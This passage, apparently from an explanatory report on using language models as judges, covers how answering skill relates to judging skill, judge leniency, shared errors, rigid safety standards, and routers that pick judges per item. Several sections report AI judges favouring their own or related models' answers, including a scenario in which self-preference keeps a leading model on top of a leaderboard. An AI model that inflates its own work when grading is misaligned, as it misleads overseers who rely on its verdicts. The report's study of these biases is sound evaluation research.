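| Judged answer right | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 75 of 80 (94%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Judged answer wrong | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| All | 88 of 120 (73%) | 42 of 80 (53%) | 97 of 120 (81%) | 33 of 80 (41%) |

E judges 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones correctly, whether or not it knows the answer itself. The gap in the bottom row, 73% when E knows the answer and 53% when it doesn't, is therefore not evidence that knowing the answer helps it judge. Knowing the answer does help F, which judges better in every row when it knows the answer.

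Partial correlation expresses this comparison as one number. For each item, let G be 1 if the judge answered the question correctly, J be 1 if its verdict was right, and A be 1 if the judged answer was right, with 0 otherwise. The partial correlation between G and J, holding A fixed, is

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. For E, r(G,J) is 0.21, r(G,A) is 0.41 and r(J,A) is 0.52. The product of the last two is also 0.21, so the partial correlation is zero. For F, r(G,J) is 0.41 and the other two are unchanged, which gives a partial correlation of 0.25.

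Lin and colleagues reported this partial correlation for 11 judges on three datasets. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never above 0.5. Their conclusion that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability seems too strong. F's partial correlation is only 0.25, yet being able to answer a question improves its judging by 19 points on right answers and 25 points on wrong ones. On MMLU Pro, where Lin and colleagues had the most data, the partial correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, so many of their judges may have benefited about as much as F does. Their estimates for grade-school mathematics are less informative, because the stronger models got almost every question right.

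A later study, *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026), lacked this control. It had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 mathematics problems and find the earliest mistake, if any, in a given solution to each. Both models scored 34 to 46 points higher on the mistake-finding task for problems they had solved. But their accuracy was only 5% to 10% on solutions with a mistake, compared with 73% to 97% on solutions without one.

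These figures imply that about 39% of the solutions in the harder problem set had no error. A program that always reported "no error" would have scored about 39% on that set, and GPT-5 scored 38.6% as a judge. Much of the apparent benefit of solving a problem may arise because solvable problems more often came with correct solutions. GPT-5's score of 30.5% for its own answers on the harder set is also far lower than expected for that model, so the grading of those answers may have been faulty.

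Having a model choose between two answers, one known to be better, avoids the bias towards judging answers "correct". *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether a model could improve flawed first answers without the user's help. The model then chose between two revisions by a smaller model, one made with the user's feedback and one without. It preferred the version with feedback 87.7% of the time on questions where it could improve the answer alone, and 72.2% of the time where it couldn't. Some questions may be harder for every judge, but the 15.5-point difference suggests that a model's ability to improve an answer is linked to its ability to judge one.

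### Giving the judge its own answer

Lin and colleagues also tested a method they call self-reference to strengthen the link between answering well and judging well. The judge first answers the question, then marks other models' answers with its own answer in the prompt as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases.

A higher correlation makes answering scores a better predictor of judging, but doesn't by itself make the judging better. Suppose judge E accepts an answer only if it matches its own. It then gives the right verdict on all 120 questions it answered correctly, and wrongly rejects the 20 right answers to questions it got wrong. On the other 60, where both answers are wrong, its verdict is right whenever the two differ, which might be 45 times. Its total rises from 130 right verdicts to 165. But a weaker judge could do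 worse with this method. If it answered only 60 of the 200 questions correctly, 45 where the answer being judged was right and 15 where it was wrong, it would give about 124 right verdicts, fewer than E's original 130.

In experiments on MMLU Pro, self-reference beat ordinary judging only for models that answered more than half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets, and they warn that a judge's own errors can carry over into its verdicts. They tested the method only for judging single answers, not for comparing answers. The method is also hard to apply to open-ended tasks such as drafting a contract, where a good answer can differ from the judge's own.

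A trusted reference answer is better still, and can make the choice of judge matter much less. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), where the judges had reference answers, Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of 1,540 verdicts. Switching judges changed each tested model's score by at most 1.6 points. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found that withholding the answer key harmed judging far more than changing the judge did. With the key, Qwen3-14B reached a kappa of 0.673, but without it neither of the two open-weight judges could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

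Other information can help in a similar way. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 judges whether user requests were safe, including requests that used recent slang. A short explanation of the unfamiliar terms raised F1 by 0.06 on average and brought models such as Llama 70B close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may therefore be easier to give a judge the missing facts than to find one that does well without them.

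### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies measure the link between answering and judging in three different settings:

- **Across all models**, from very weak to very strong, Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found high correlations.
- **Among the strong models of a roster**, the correlation is likely to be much lower, because the models differ less in answering ability.
- **Item by item within one model**, Lin and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations. These help to predict when a given judge will fail, but they don't show which judge to choose.

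A router depends mostly on the second of these, and the drop in correlation there is partly a matter of arithmetic, known as range restriction. Suppose answering ability and judging ability have a correlation of 0.8 across all models. Answering ability then accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in judging, and other factors account for 36%. Now keep only strong models, whose answering scores are 30% as spread out. The variance due to answering ability shrinks to 0.64 × 0.3², or 0.058, while the variance from other factors stays at 0.36. The new correlation is

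r = √[0.058 / (0.058 + 0.36)] ≈ 0.37

If answering and judging ability both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 between them means that the better answerer of two randomly chosen models is also the better judge about 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.37, this falls to about 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Liu and colleagues published scores for 23 models, which can be used to check whether models that answer well also judge well. The table shows Spearman correlations between answering and judging for all 23 models and for the ten best answerers. It uses two answering scores, and the same ten models are in the top ten on both. One is the style-controlled Arena-Hard score, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The other is the share of Arena-Hard comparisons a model won with GPT-4o as the judge.

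| Answering score | Reference for judging | All 23 models | Ten best answerers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-controlled Arena-Hard | GPT-4o | 0.80 | −0.37 |
| Style-controlled Arena-Hard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Wins according to GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wins according to GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.59 |

The correlation is lower among the ten best answerers in every row, and with style-controlled scores it disappears or turns negative. These ten models' style-controlled scores are just over 30% as spread out as the full set's, and this narrower range alone would lower the correlation to about 0.4 in the top two rows. Differences in preferences between the leaderboard's judge and the reference for judging may explain some of the remaining drop. Chance may also contribute, because a correlation from ten models is very imprecise. For example, the 95% interval around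 0.46 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8.

Claude 3.5 Haiku can rank above Qwen 2.5 72B for its answers and still be the worse judge. Haiku came second on style-controlled Arena-Hard with 81.8, while Qwen scored 69.0. But Qwen scored higher as a judge, by 79.2 to 62.0 with GPT-4o as the reference and by 72.7 to 62.0 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o alone. The reversal does depend on the leaderboard. By GPT-4o's judgments, Haiku won 59.2% of its comparisons and Qwen 63.9%, so an evaluator who used that ranking would have picked the better judge.

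Item difficulty also matters. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were consistently better at checking solutions. On easy problems, strong models with similar solving ability differed widely as checkers, partly because some missed subtle mistakes. A study's result can therefore depend on how hard its questions are for the judges it tests.

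### Tests on newer models

Later studies haven't repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison on the strongest models of 2026, but some are relevant to it. In the largest, *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 recent models as judges of paired conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. In each pair, one conversation contained a single flaw, such as a made-up answer or a forgotten instruction. The judge had to pick the better conversation, find the turn with the flaw and name the type of flaw, and got credit only if all three were right.

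Tang and colleagues conclude that strong generation doesn't directly translate into strong judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first as a judge, with a rating of 1959. Claude Opus 4.7, then the top Claude model, ranked eleventh with 1510, behind the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. On this scale, Gemini would be right about 93% of the time on a pair that Opus 4.7 gets right half the time. The older Opus 4.6 also beat Opus 4.7 by a wide margin, and four rewritten prompts didn't close the gap.

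GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, though, and this affected the ranking. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write them instead, Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while the order of the other 19 models barely changed. An evaluator should therefore be careful when comparing these two models on either version. The comparison among Claude models is fairer on the original version, since none of them wrote it. The study is also limited because it relied on the models' general standing instead of measuring how well each one answers questions in the three domains.

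The ranking of the judges was broadly the same in all three subjects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall whichever model wrote the conversations. For this task, choosing a judge by reputation could therefore give worse results than using one well-tested judge for every subject.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) is weaker evidence in the same direction. Among its seven judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest general model but came last at detecting omissions in answers, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. The correlation between general ability and this skill was −0.27. But only 50 items tested this skill, and the judges' scores spanned only ten points, so the exact order could easily be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 had also written the flawed answers in this version of the test, although the correlation was negative in the original version too.

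### Using answering scores to make a shortlist

An evaluator can still use answering scores to rule out weak judges. In Liu and colleagues' results, 13 of the 23 models won more than half of their Arena-Hard comparisons according to GPT-4o. Each of those 13 was a better judge than any of the other ten, whether the reference was GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-4o as the reference, the lowest judging score among the 13 was 62.0, and the highest among the other ten was 55.1.

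Answering scores were much less useful for identifying the best judge within the stronger group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on style-controlled Arena-Hard. It was the best judge when measured against Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts, but 10.8 points worse than the best when measured against GPT-4o's. An earlier version of GPT-4o won the most comparisons when GPT-4o judged them. As a judge, it was only 0.4 points behind the best by GPT-4o's verdicts, but 6.9 points behind by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Choosing the top answerer as the judge seemed to work well only when the reference verdicts came from a model made by the same company.

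These results are for general requests, and there is less evidence for separate subjects. Chen and colleagues' correlations are the most relevant, but they cover only three kinds of task and include models that few evaluators would now consider as judges. An evaluator can reasonably use public scores in law or medicine to drop the weakest candidates, which leaves fewer judges to test on expensive expert labels. Choosing among the rest requires expert verdicts or an objective check, because another model's verdicts may favour judges that resemble it.

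## Why can a domain's strongest model still be a poor judge?

Among the strongest models, answering ability didn't separate the better judges from the worse ones, partly because a judge also has to be willing to give low scores, treat its own work like anyone else's and apply standards it might not choose itself. Greater capability helps with some of these requirements but hardly helps with others.

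### Leniency

A judge that rarely gives low scores will miss most bad answers, however much it knows. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, tested judges on 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Each judge scored the messages from 0 to 5 on six qualities, such as empathy and the handling of a crisis. The average scores of three commercial judges determined which messages counted as failures. Of seven models with freely downloadable weights, three often failed to return scores in the required format. Three others, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, gave nearly every message a 4 or 5 and caught 0% to 2% of the failures. Only Gemma-4-26B used the low end of the scale much, and it caught 31%.

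A modest bias can do this much damage because only low scores count as failures. In this test, a reply to a person in crisis fails if it scores below 2.5. If a judge scores every reply two points higher than an expert would, a reply that deserves a 1 gets a 3. The judge misses every failure that the expert scored 1 or 2, even if it ranks the replies perfectly.

Keeman and Keeman describe the open judges' problem as one of disposition rather than capability. In their view, ordinary chat training makes models agreeable, while commercial developers also train their models to grade. They note that Qwen3-14B barely outperformed the smaller Qwen3-8B. But a merely generous judge would still rank messages sensibly, whereas Qwen3-14B's overall scores had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the commercial judges' average. Either it detected differences that disappeared when it squeezed its scores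 into the top of the scale, or it detected few in the first place.

To build a stricter judge, Keeman and Keeman fine-tuned Gemma-4-26B on a blend of the three commercial judges' scores. They chose the weights separately for each quality, guided by one psychologist's ratings of 201 messages. For empathy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 60% of the weight and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most lenient of the three, got 15%. The resulting judge, aipsy-judge-1.0, detected 92% of crises and caught 49% of failures, compared with 22% of failures for the original Gemma model on the full set of messages. Its agreement with the blended scores, measured by intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.64 to 0.75 on overall quality. Agreement fell slightly on the safety of advice, from 0.36 to 0.33, and on discouraging unhealthy dependence, from 0.78 to 0.735.

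These results show that training can make a judge stricter, but they don't establish how well it would agree with psychologists in general. The reference is the same blend the judge learned to imitate, and the training examples came from the same set of messages. Keeman and Keeman also started with the one open model that already gave low scores, so it is unclear whether training would work on Qwen or Phi.

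Leading commercial models can be too lenient as well. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four models replied to each shortened conversation. A good reply would recognise that information was missing, for example by asking a question, instead of answering confidently. The same four models judged all 200 replies, and clinicians judged a sample of 50. On that sample, the LLM judges approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other.

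The gap between commercial judges and small open ones suggests that greater capability sometimes reduces leniency, though training in grading could also explain the gap. GPT-5.5's results show that a strong model can still be lenient. Evaluators can check for leniency by measuring the share of bad answers each judge catches, separately from its overall accuracy.

### Kinship

Afrasyab's study also includes results for a model judging its own work. The table gives the percentage of each model's replies that each judge approved.

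| Replies by | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge: Grok 4.3 | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |

GPT-5.5 came second of the four models when it was the only judge. The other providers' judges approved 70% of its replies on average, which would put it third, not far above Gemini 3.5 Flash at 67%.

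About 5 points of this 16-point difference come from GPT-5.5's general leniency as a judge. It approved 83% of the other three models' replies on average, compared with 78% for the other judges. The remaining 11 points may reflect a preference for its own replies.

With only 50 conversations, chance could explain those 11 points. The evidence for self-preference across all four models is somewhat stronger. Afrasyab compared all 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models. Judges favoured their paired models most under the true pairing, which would happen by chance one time in 24, or about 4%. The study had only one model per provider, so it can't show whether judges favour their provider's models in general or just a familiar style.

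The same adjustment matters for Keeman and Keeman's results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored messages from its own family 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. The paper's averages imply that it also scored other models' messages about 0.55 points higher, so its preference for its own family is roughly 0.4 points. Even this may be partly leniency, because the other judges gave Gemini's messages the lowest scores, and a lenient judge has the most room to score higher than others on poor messages.

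Routing can worsen the problem of models favouring their own answers. The model that answers best in a domain is often one of the systems being tested there, so a router that follows the leaderboard will assign it to judge its own answers. With one judge for all domains, at most one provider's models benefit, and the evaluator can avoid this by choosing a judge from outside the test. But routing by leaderboard can favour the leading system in every domain.

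That advantage can also keep a model at the top after a rival has overtaken it. Suppose model P leads a medical leaderboard and therefore becomes the medical judge. Its rival Q then improves until 74% of its answers are acceptable, compared with 70% of P's. If P judges Q fairly but overstates its own rate by ten points, P will score 80% and Q 74%. If those scores feed back into the leaderboard, P stays in first place and remains the judge.

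### Barring related judges

The obvious remedy is to stop a judge from evaluating its own answers or those of related models. For a comparison of two answers, this rules out any judge related to either model that wrote them.

The best judge may be unavailable if models are not allowed to grade their own answers. In the invented run, if the assistant under test is built on judge B, the router must send medical items to C, which lowers overall accuracy from 86% to 83.7%. This may still be worthwhile when the aim is to compare systems. If C's extra errors affect all systems equally, testing more items will reduce the uncertainty they cause, whereas B's preference for its own answers would remain however many items were tested.

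Excluding each model's own judge also means that different judges score different models. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 loses the most lenient judge while the other three models keep it, which explains part of GPT-5.5's fall from 86% to 70%. Afrasyab therefore treats the exclusion as a check on the results, not as a corrected ranking.

A better rule is to bar any judge related to any system in the comparison, then use the same judge for every system's answer to a given question. But if the test includes models from every major provider, only weaker or less familiar judges may remain. The evaluator can then try several related judges and check whether the ranking changes. Afrasyab found that averaging all four judges' scores gave the same ranking whichever judge was dropped, so the misleading result came from using GPT-5.5 alone.

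Being better at generating answers doesn't reliably rid a model of self-preference. In Chen and colleagues' tests, stronger models were if anything more likely to stand by their own answer when it was wrong. Self-preference does less harm when a model's answers are nearly always good. In Afrasyab's study, Claude Opus 4.8 approved 94% of its own replies and the other judges approved 92% of them, which left little room for undeserved approval.

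### Shared errors

A judge can also favour an unrelated model if the two make the same mistakes. For example, a judge that treats a repealed statute as current law will accept an answer that relies on it, whichever model wrote the answer.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models' mistakes. Their measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure captures how much more they agree than their accuracy would predict. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

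Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of five-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, they will give the same answer 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 4 = 65% of the time. If they actually agree on 86% of questions, their similarity is (0.86 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.6. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, not just their final choices.)

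Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them on this measure, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, the strongest judge will increasingly share the blind spots of the strong models it evaluates. Excluding judges from the same family as the model being evaluated would only partly help, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

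This pattern fits the earlier finding that a model's judgments were 15.5 percentage points less accurate where it couldn't improve an answer unaided. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* also tested whether a stronger judge would help. The researchers planted errors in the answers, for instance by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. They kept the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, so a good judge should have preferred that revision.

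| Model that wrote the revisions | Correct choices when it judged them itself | Correct choices by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% | 54.6% |

A stronger judge helped with the errors that were too hard for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but not with those that were too hard for Gemini 3 Flash, which were probably hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro too. Shared errors therefore seem to disappear when the judge is far more capable than the system it evaluates. A router that chooses among leading models to evaluate other leading models will rarely have a judge that far ahead.

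Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an original answer with the same answer containing a planted error, it preferred the original 97% to 99% of the time. The two revisions, one written with feedback and one without, differed in many other ways, and the one without feedback tended to contain more changes of style, which may have distracted the judge. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the revisions came only from cases where a model had failed to fix the error on its own. Still, when the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro what the error was, it judged well whether a revision had fixed it, with a kappa of 0.81 against human checks. Pointing out the likely problem may therefore help more than switching to another strong judge.

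Training a judge on other models' verdicts can pass on the errors those models share. All three commercial judges in Keeman and Keeman's study tended to mistake warmth for empathy. In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm, and the chatbot replied warmly without directing the user to urgent help. The psychologist gave the reply 0 for empathy, but even the strictest commercial judge gave it 4. Any weighted average of those judges' scores would be at least 4, so a judge trained on such an average would be unlikely to learn the psychologist's view.

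### Fixed standards

An evaluator may want a judge to apply unusual rules. A school's chatbot and a novelist's assistant, for example, need different rules about violence. The evaluator can write those rules into the grading prompt, but the judge may still apply the standards it learned in training.

Alloula and colleagues tested this by changing the definition of "safe" that they gave to 13 judges. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a request for resources about self-harm. On a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new definitions required them to change more than 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

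When the prompt omitted the standard definition, the judges' accuracy under that definition changed by no more than two points. High accuracy on an ordinary safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge is following the evaluator's rules, because the judge may already hold similar standards.

Judges adapted more than twice as well when the researchers kept the same definitions but labelled the classes "1" and "2" and did not mention safety. The judges evidently understood much of what the new definitions required but had trouble applying it once the task was called safety. A simple lack of capability is therefore unlikely to explain their difficulty.

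Another test defined only mentions of ball sports as unsafe. Most judges applied this definition easily to sports-related prompts. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the prompts that were harmful in the ordinary sense and had nothing to do with ball sports. Two of the three judges built for safety also did poorly, another case of specialists adapting badly to new criteria.

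Judges that adapted well to one new definition tended to adapt well to the other. But adapting well was not consistently linked to accuracy under the standard definition. A router that ranks judges by standard accuracy could therefore send items with unusual rules to an inflexible judge. To prevent this, the evaluator can include labelled items whose correct verdict changes under the unusual rule. For instance, a law firm that wants to fail any answer without a citation should test judges on answers that are legally correct but cite nothing.

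The problem also affects empathy scores. Keeman and Keeman told judges to score empathy no higher than 3 when a reply only made a show of warmth. In the cases where the commercial judges differed most from the psychologist, they gave such replies 4 or 5, while the psychologist usually gave 1 or 2.

### Taste

Some judgements have no answer key, and the evaluator wants to know what experienced people would prefer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

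Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, so the models were judging the kind of work they can produce themselves. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and gave them scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

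This selection matters because, before any discussion or filtering, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The 77% estimate therefore applies to unusually clear cases. Even in those cases, the reference verdict is one researcher's preference, which may not predict whether the research would succeed.

The sample is also small. A judge that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5 scored just above that range, and every other model scored within it. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is larger than ordinary sampling error would explain, but these calculations understate the uncertainty because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

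Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted their stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the affected pairs, but there were only 18 of them.

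Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, but no other model tested at several effort levels improved consistently. One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the models nor the humans had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Longer reviews and access to earlier research might improve both the models' choices and the reference verdicts.

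Newer models weren't reliably better at judging research proposals. Claude Opus 5, one of the latest models Baig and colleagues tested, got a score that chance could explain. The sample is too small to rank the models, but these results give no reason to expect each new model to be a better judge.

Models can do very well at research when experiments give them feedback. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding model carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half the computing power. This doesn't contradict the *TASTE* results, because that benchmark used different models and tests a different skill. In *TasteVal* a model can learn from a failed experiment, while in *TASTE* it must decide which of two ideas is more promising before anyone has tried either.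 A router that used results like *TasteVal*'s to choose a judge for research proposals would be relying on a skill that may not carry over.

A high general ranking doesn't guarantee good work on particular tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, whose tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, where quality is partly a matter of taste.

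A model that prefers its own output to better human work on a task may be biased toward output from its own model family, a poor judge of quality, or both. An evaluator could distinguish these causes by asking the model to compare the human work with output from another provider's model. If it then chose the human work, barring it from judging its own output would solve much of the problem. If it still chose the other model's output, the evaluator would need a judge tested against experts' preferences for that kind of task.

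## How does a router learn judge reliability from labelled examples?

A router uses the results of testing judges against expert verdicts to choose judges for each new item. The simplest router stores each judge's accuracy in each domain. More elaborate routers use a trained model to predict which judges will be right about an item, or which judge is good enough for its price.

Both kinds start from every judge's verdict on every labelled item. *LLMRouter* (2026), a software framework for building model routers, stores such results in a table of each candidate's performance and cost on each query. The table supplies the training examples and lets the evaluator test any routing rule on held-out items without calling the judges again.

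### A lookup table

A lookup router has two parts. The evaluator runs the first once and the second for every new item.

```
BUILD
for each domain d:
    for each judge j in the roster:
        accuracy[j, d] = share of labelled items in d
                         on which j matched the reference verdict
    best[d] = the judge with the highest accuracy[j, d]
default = the judge with the highest accuracy on all labelled items

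USE
for each new item x:
    d, confidence = classify_domain(x)
    if d is in the table and confidence >= threshold:
        judge = best[d]
    else:
        judge = default
    verdict = judge(x)
```

The default judge handles items that fit no domain, such as a question about tax in a run built for law, medicine and code. The judge with the highest accuracy across all labelled items is a sensible default, but that accuracy may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. An evaluator who expects many such items should collect and label some, then choose the judge that is most accurate on them as the default.

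Some items fit two domains. If the classifier gives a probability for each domain, the router can weight each judge's accuracies by those probabilities. In the invented run, judge A is right on 86% of law items and 80% of code items, and judge C is right on 75% and 88%. For a question about software licences that the classifier rates 60% law and 40% code, A's expected accuracy is 0.6 × 86 + 0.4 × 80 = 83.6%, and C's is 80.2%. The router should call A whenever the probability of law is above about 42%.

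The evaluator doesn't need a classifier when the table lists criteria instead of subjects. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) assigned each of five story qualities, such as empathy and engagement, to one judge configuration. Llama 3.1 70B filled three of the five places, so the table was less varied than its five entries suggest. The routed judges tended to prefer stories by reasoning models, as did the individual configurations, and a lookup table can't remove a preference that its judges share.

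An elaborate router is worth using only if it beats a simple one. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared ten methods of choosing which model answers a question, using over 400,000 instances from 21 datasets and 33 models. Many performed about equally well, and several, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. Choosing a judge is a different task, but a complicated rule can fit noise there too.

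### Variation within a domain

A lookup table treats all items in a domain alike. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) argues that task type isn't enough to choose a model for coding, because a model can be nearly perfect on easy tasks and fail on hard tasks of the same type. A router also has to estimate difficulty before anyone has attempted the task. The paper's framework estimates it from visible features such as the size of the code base, the length of the request and whether the request includes an error log.

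Judges' accuracy also varies with difficulty. *RubricEval* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether answers followed instructions, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. On easy items, strong judges such as Qwen3-235B reached about 90%. On hard items, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 56%. Like domain, difficulty helps with routing only when it changes which judge is best, or when a cheap judge matches an expensive one on easy items.

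Results on single items can also exaggerate how much a router could learn. *Mixture of Graders* compared 13 ways of prompting a judge to grade mathematical solutions. With hindsight, the best strategy for a problem differed from the best fixed strategy in 76% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign of large potential gains. But if all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only by chance, with no ties, the best strategy for a problem would differ from any fixed choice in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The 76% figure alone therefore doesn't show that a router could predict which strategy will be best.

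### Predicting reliability for each item

The most fully described router of this kind is Jury-on-Demand, which a team at the bank Wells Fargo presented in *Who Judges the Judge?* in December 2025. It predicts how reliable each judge will be on an item, then calls several of the judges with the highest predicted reliability. The team tested it on summarisation, where judges score a summary of a source text, and on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model retrieves passages and answers a question from them.

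The method has five steps:

1. **Measure the text.** The system computes roughly 50 numbers for each text involved, including the source and the answer. They cover length, readability, counts of names and numbers, and similarity to ten topics such as law, banking and sport. Ten more come from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
2. **Label each judge's past scores.** The system rescales human and judge scores to run from 0 to 1. It labels a judge's score "good" if it falls within a set tolerance of the human score, and "bad" otherwise.
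3. **Train the predictors.** For each judge, task and metric, the system trains a separate classifier to predict the probability of a good score. The classifier is XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Ten judges, two tasks and three metrics require 60 classifiers.
4. **Choose the panel.** For a new item, the system ranks the judges by predicted reliability and calls the top K. The researchers choose K in advance on separate validation items.
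5. **Combine the scores.** The final score is a weighted average, with each judge's weight proportional to its predicted reliability.

Suppose the team in the invented run uses this method to score summaries of hospital notes for completeness, from 1 to 5. On one training item the expert gives 4, which rescales to 0.75. Judge A gives 3 (0.5), B gives 4 (0.75) and C gives 5 (1.0). Only B's score counts as good if the tolerance is zero, but all three scores do if it is 0.25, which is one point on the original scale.

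For a new summary, the classifiers predict reliabilities of 0.45 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.60 for C. With K set to 2, the system calls only B and C. B's weight is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.57, and C's is 0.43. If B gives the summary a 2 and C gives it a 4, the final score is 0.57 × 2 + 0.43 × 4, or about 2.9. The two weights are fairly close even though the predictions differ by 0.20, so the system adapts to this summary mainly by leaving A out.

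The researchers allowed a different tolerance for each judge's classifier, which makes the ranking harder to interpret. If judge B's 0.80 is the chance of scoring within one point of the expert and C's 0.60 is the chance of an exact match, C may well be the better judge. Separate tolerances brought little benefit in their tests. On the completeness of summaries, they gave a Kendall's tau of 0.48 with human scores, against 0.47 for either shared tolerance.

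### Results of Jury-on-Demand

The roster had ten models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three metrics were groundedness (whether the source supports the text), completeness and relevance. For each task and metric, the researchers pooled three or four human-annotated or partly artificial datasets and used 60% of the items for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They repeated this ten times with different random splits.

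The table gives the average Kendall's tau with the reference scores. The fixed panel is the best of four the researchers tried. The four included a plain average of all ten judges and a weighted sum fitted to the human scores.

| Task and metric | Jury-on-Demand | Best fixed panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, completeness | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Summaries, groundedness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
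| Summaries, relevance | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RAG, completeness | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| RAG, groundedness | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| RAG, relevance | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Jury-on-Demand did not have the highest average for the groundedness of summaries and only tied for the highest on their relevance, although the paper's text gives it the highest average in all six rows. Its advantage on RAG groundedness was small but consistent across the ten runs. Those runs reshuffle the same items, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments.

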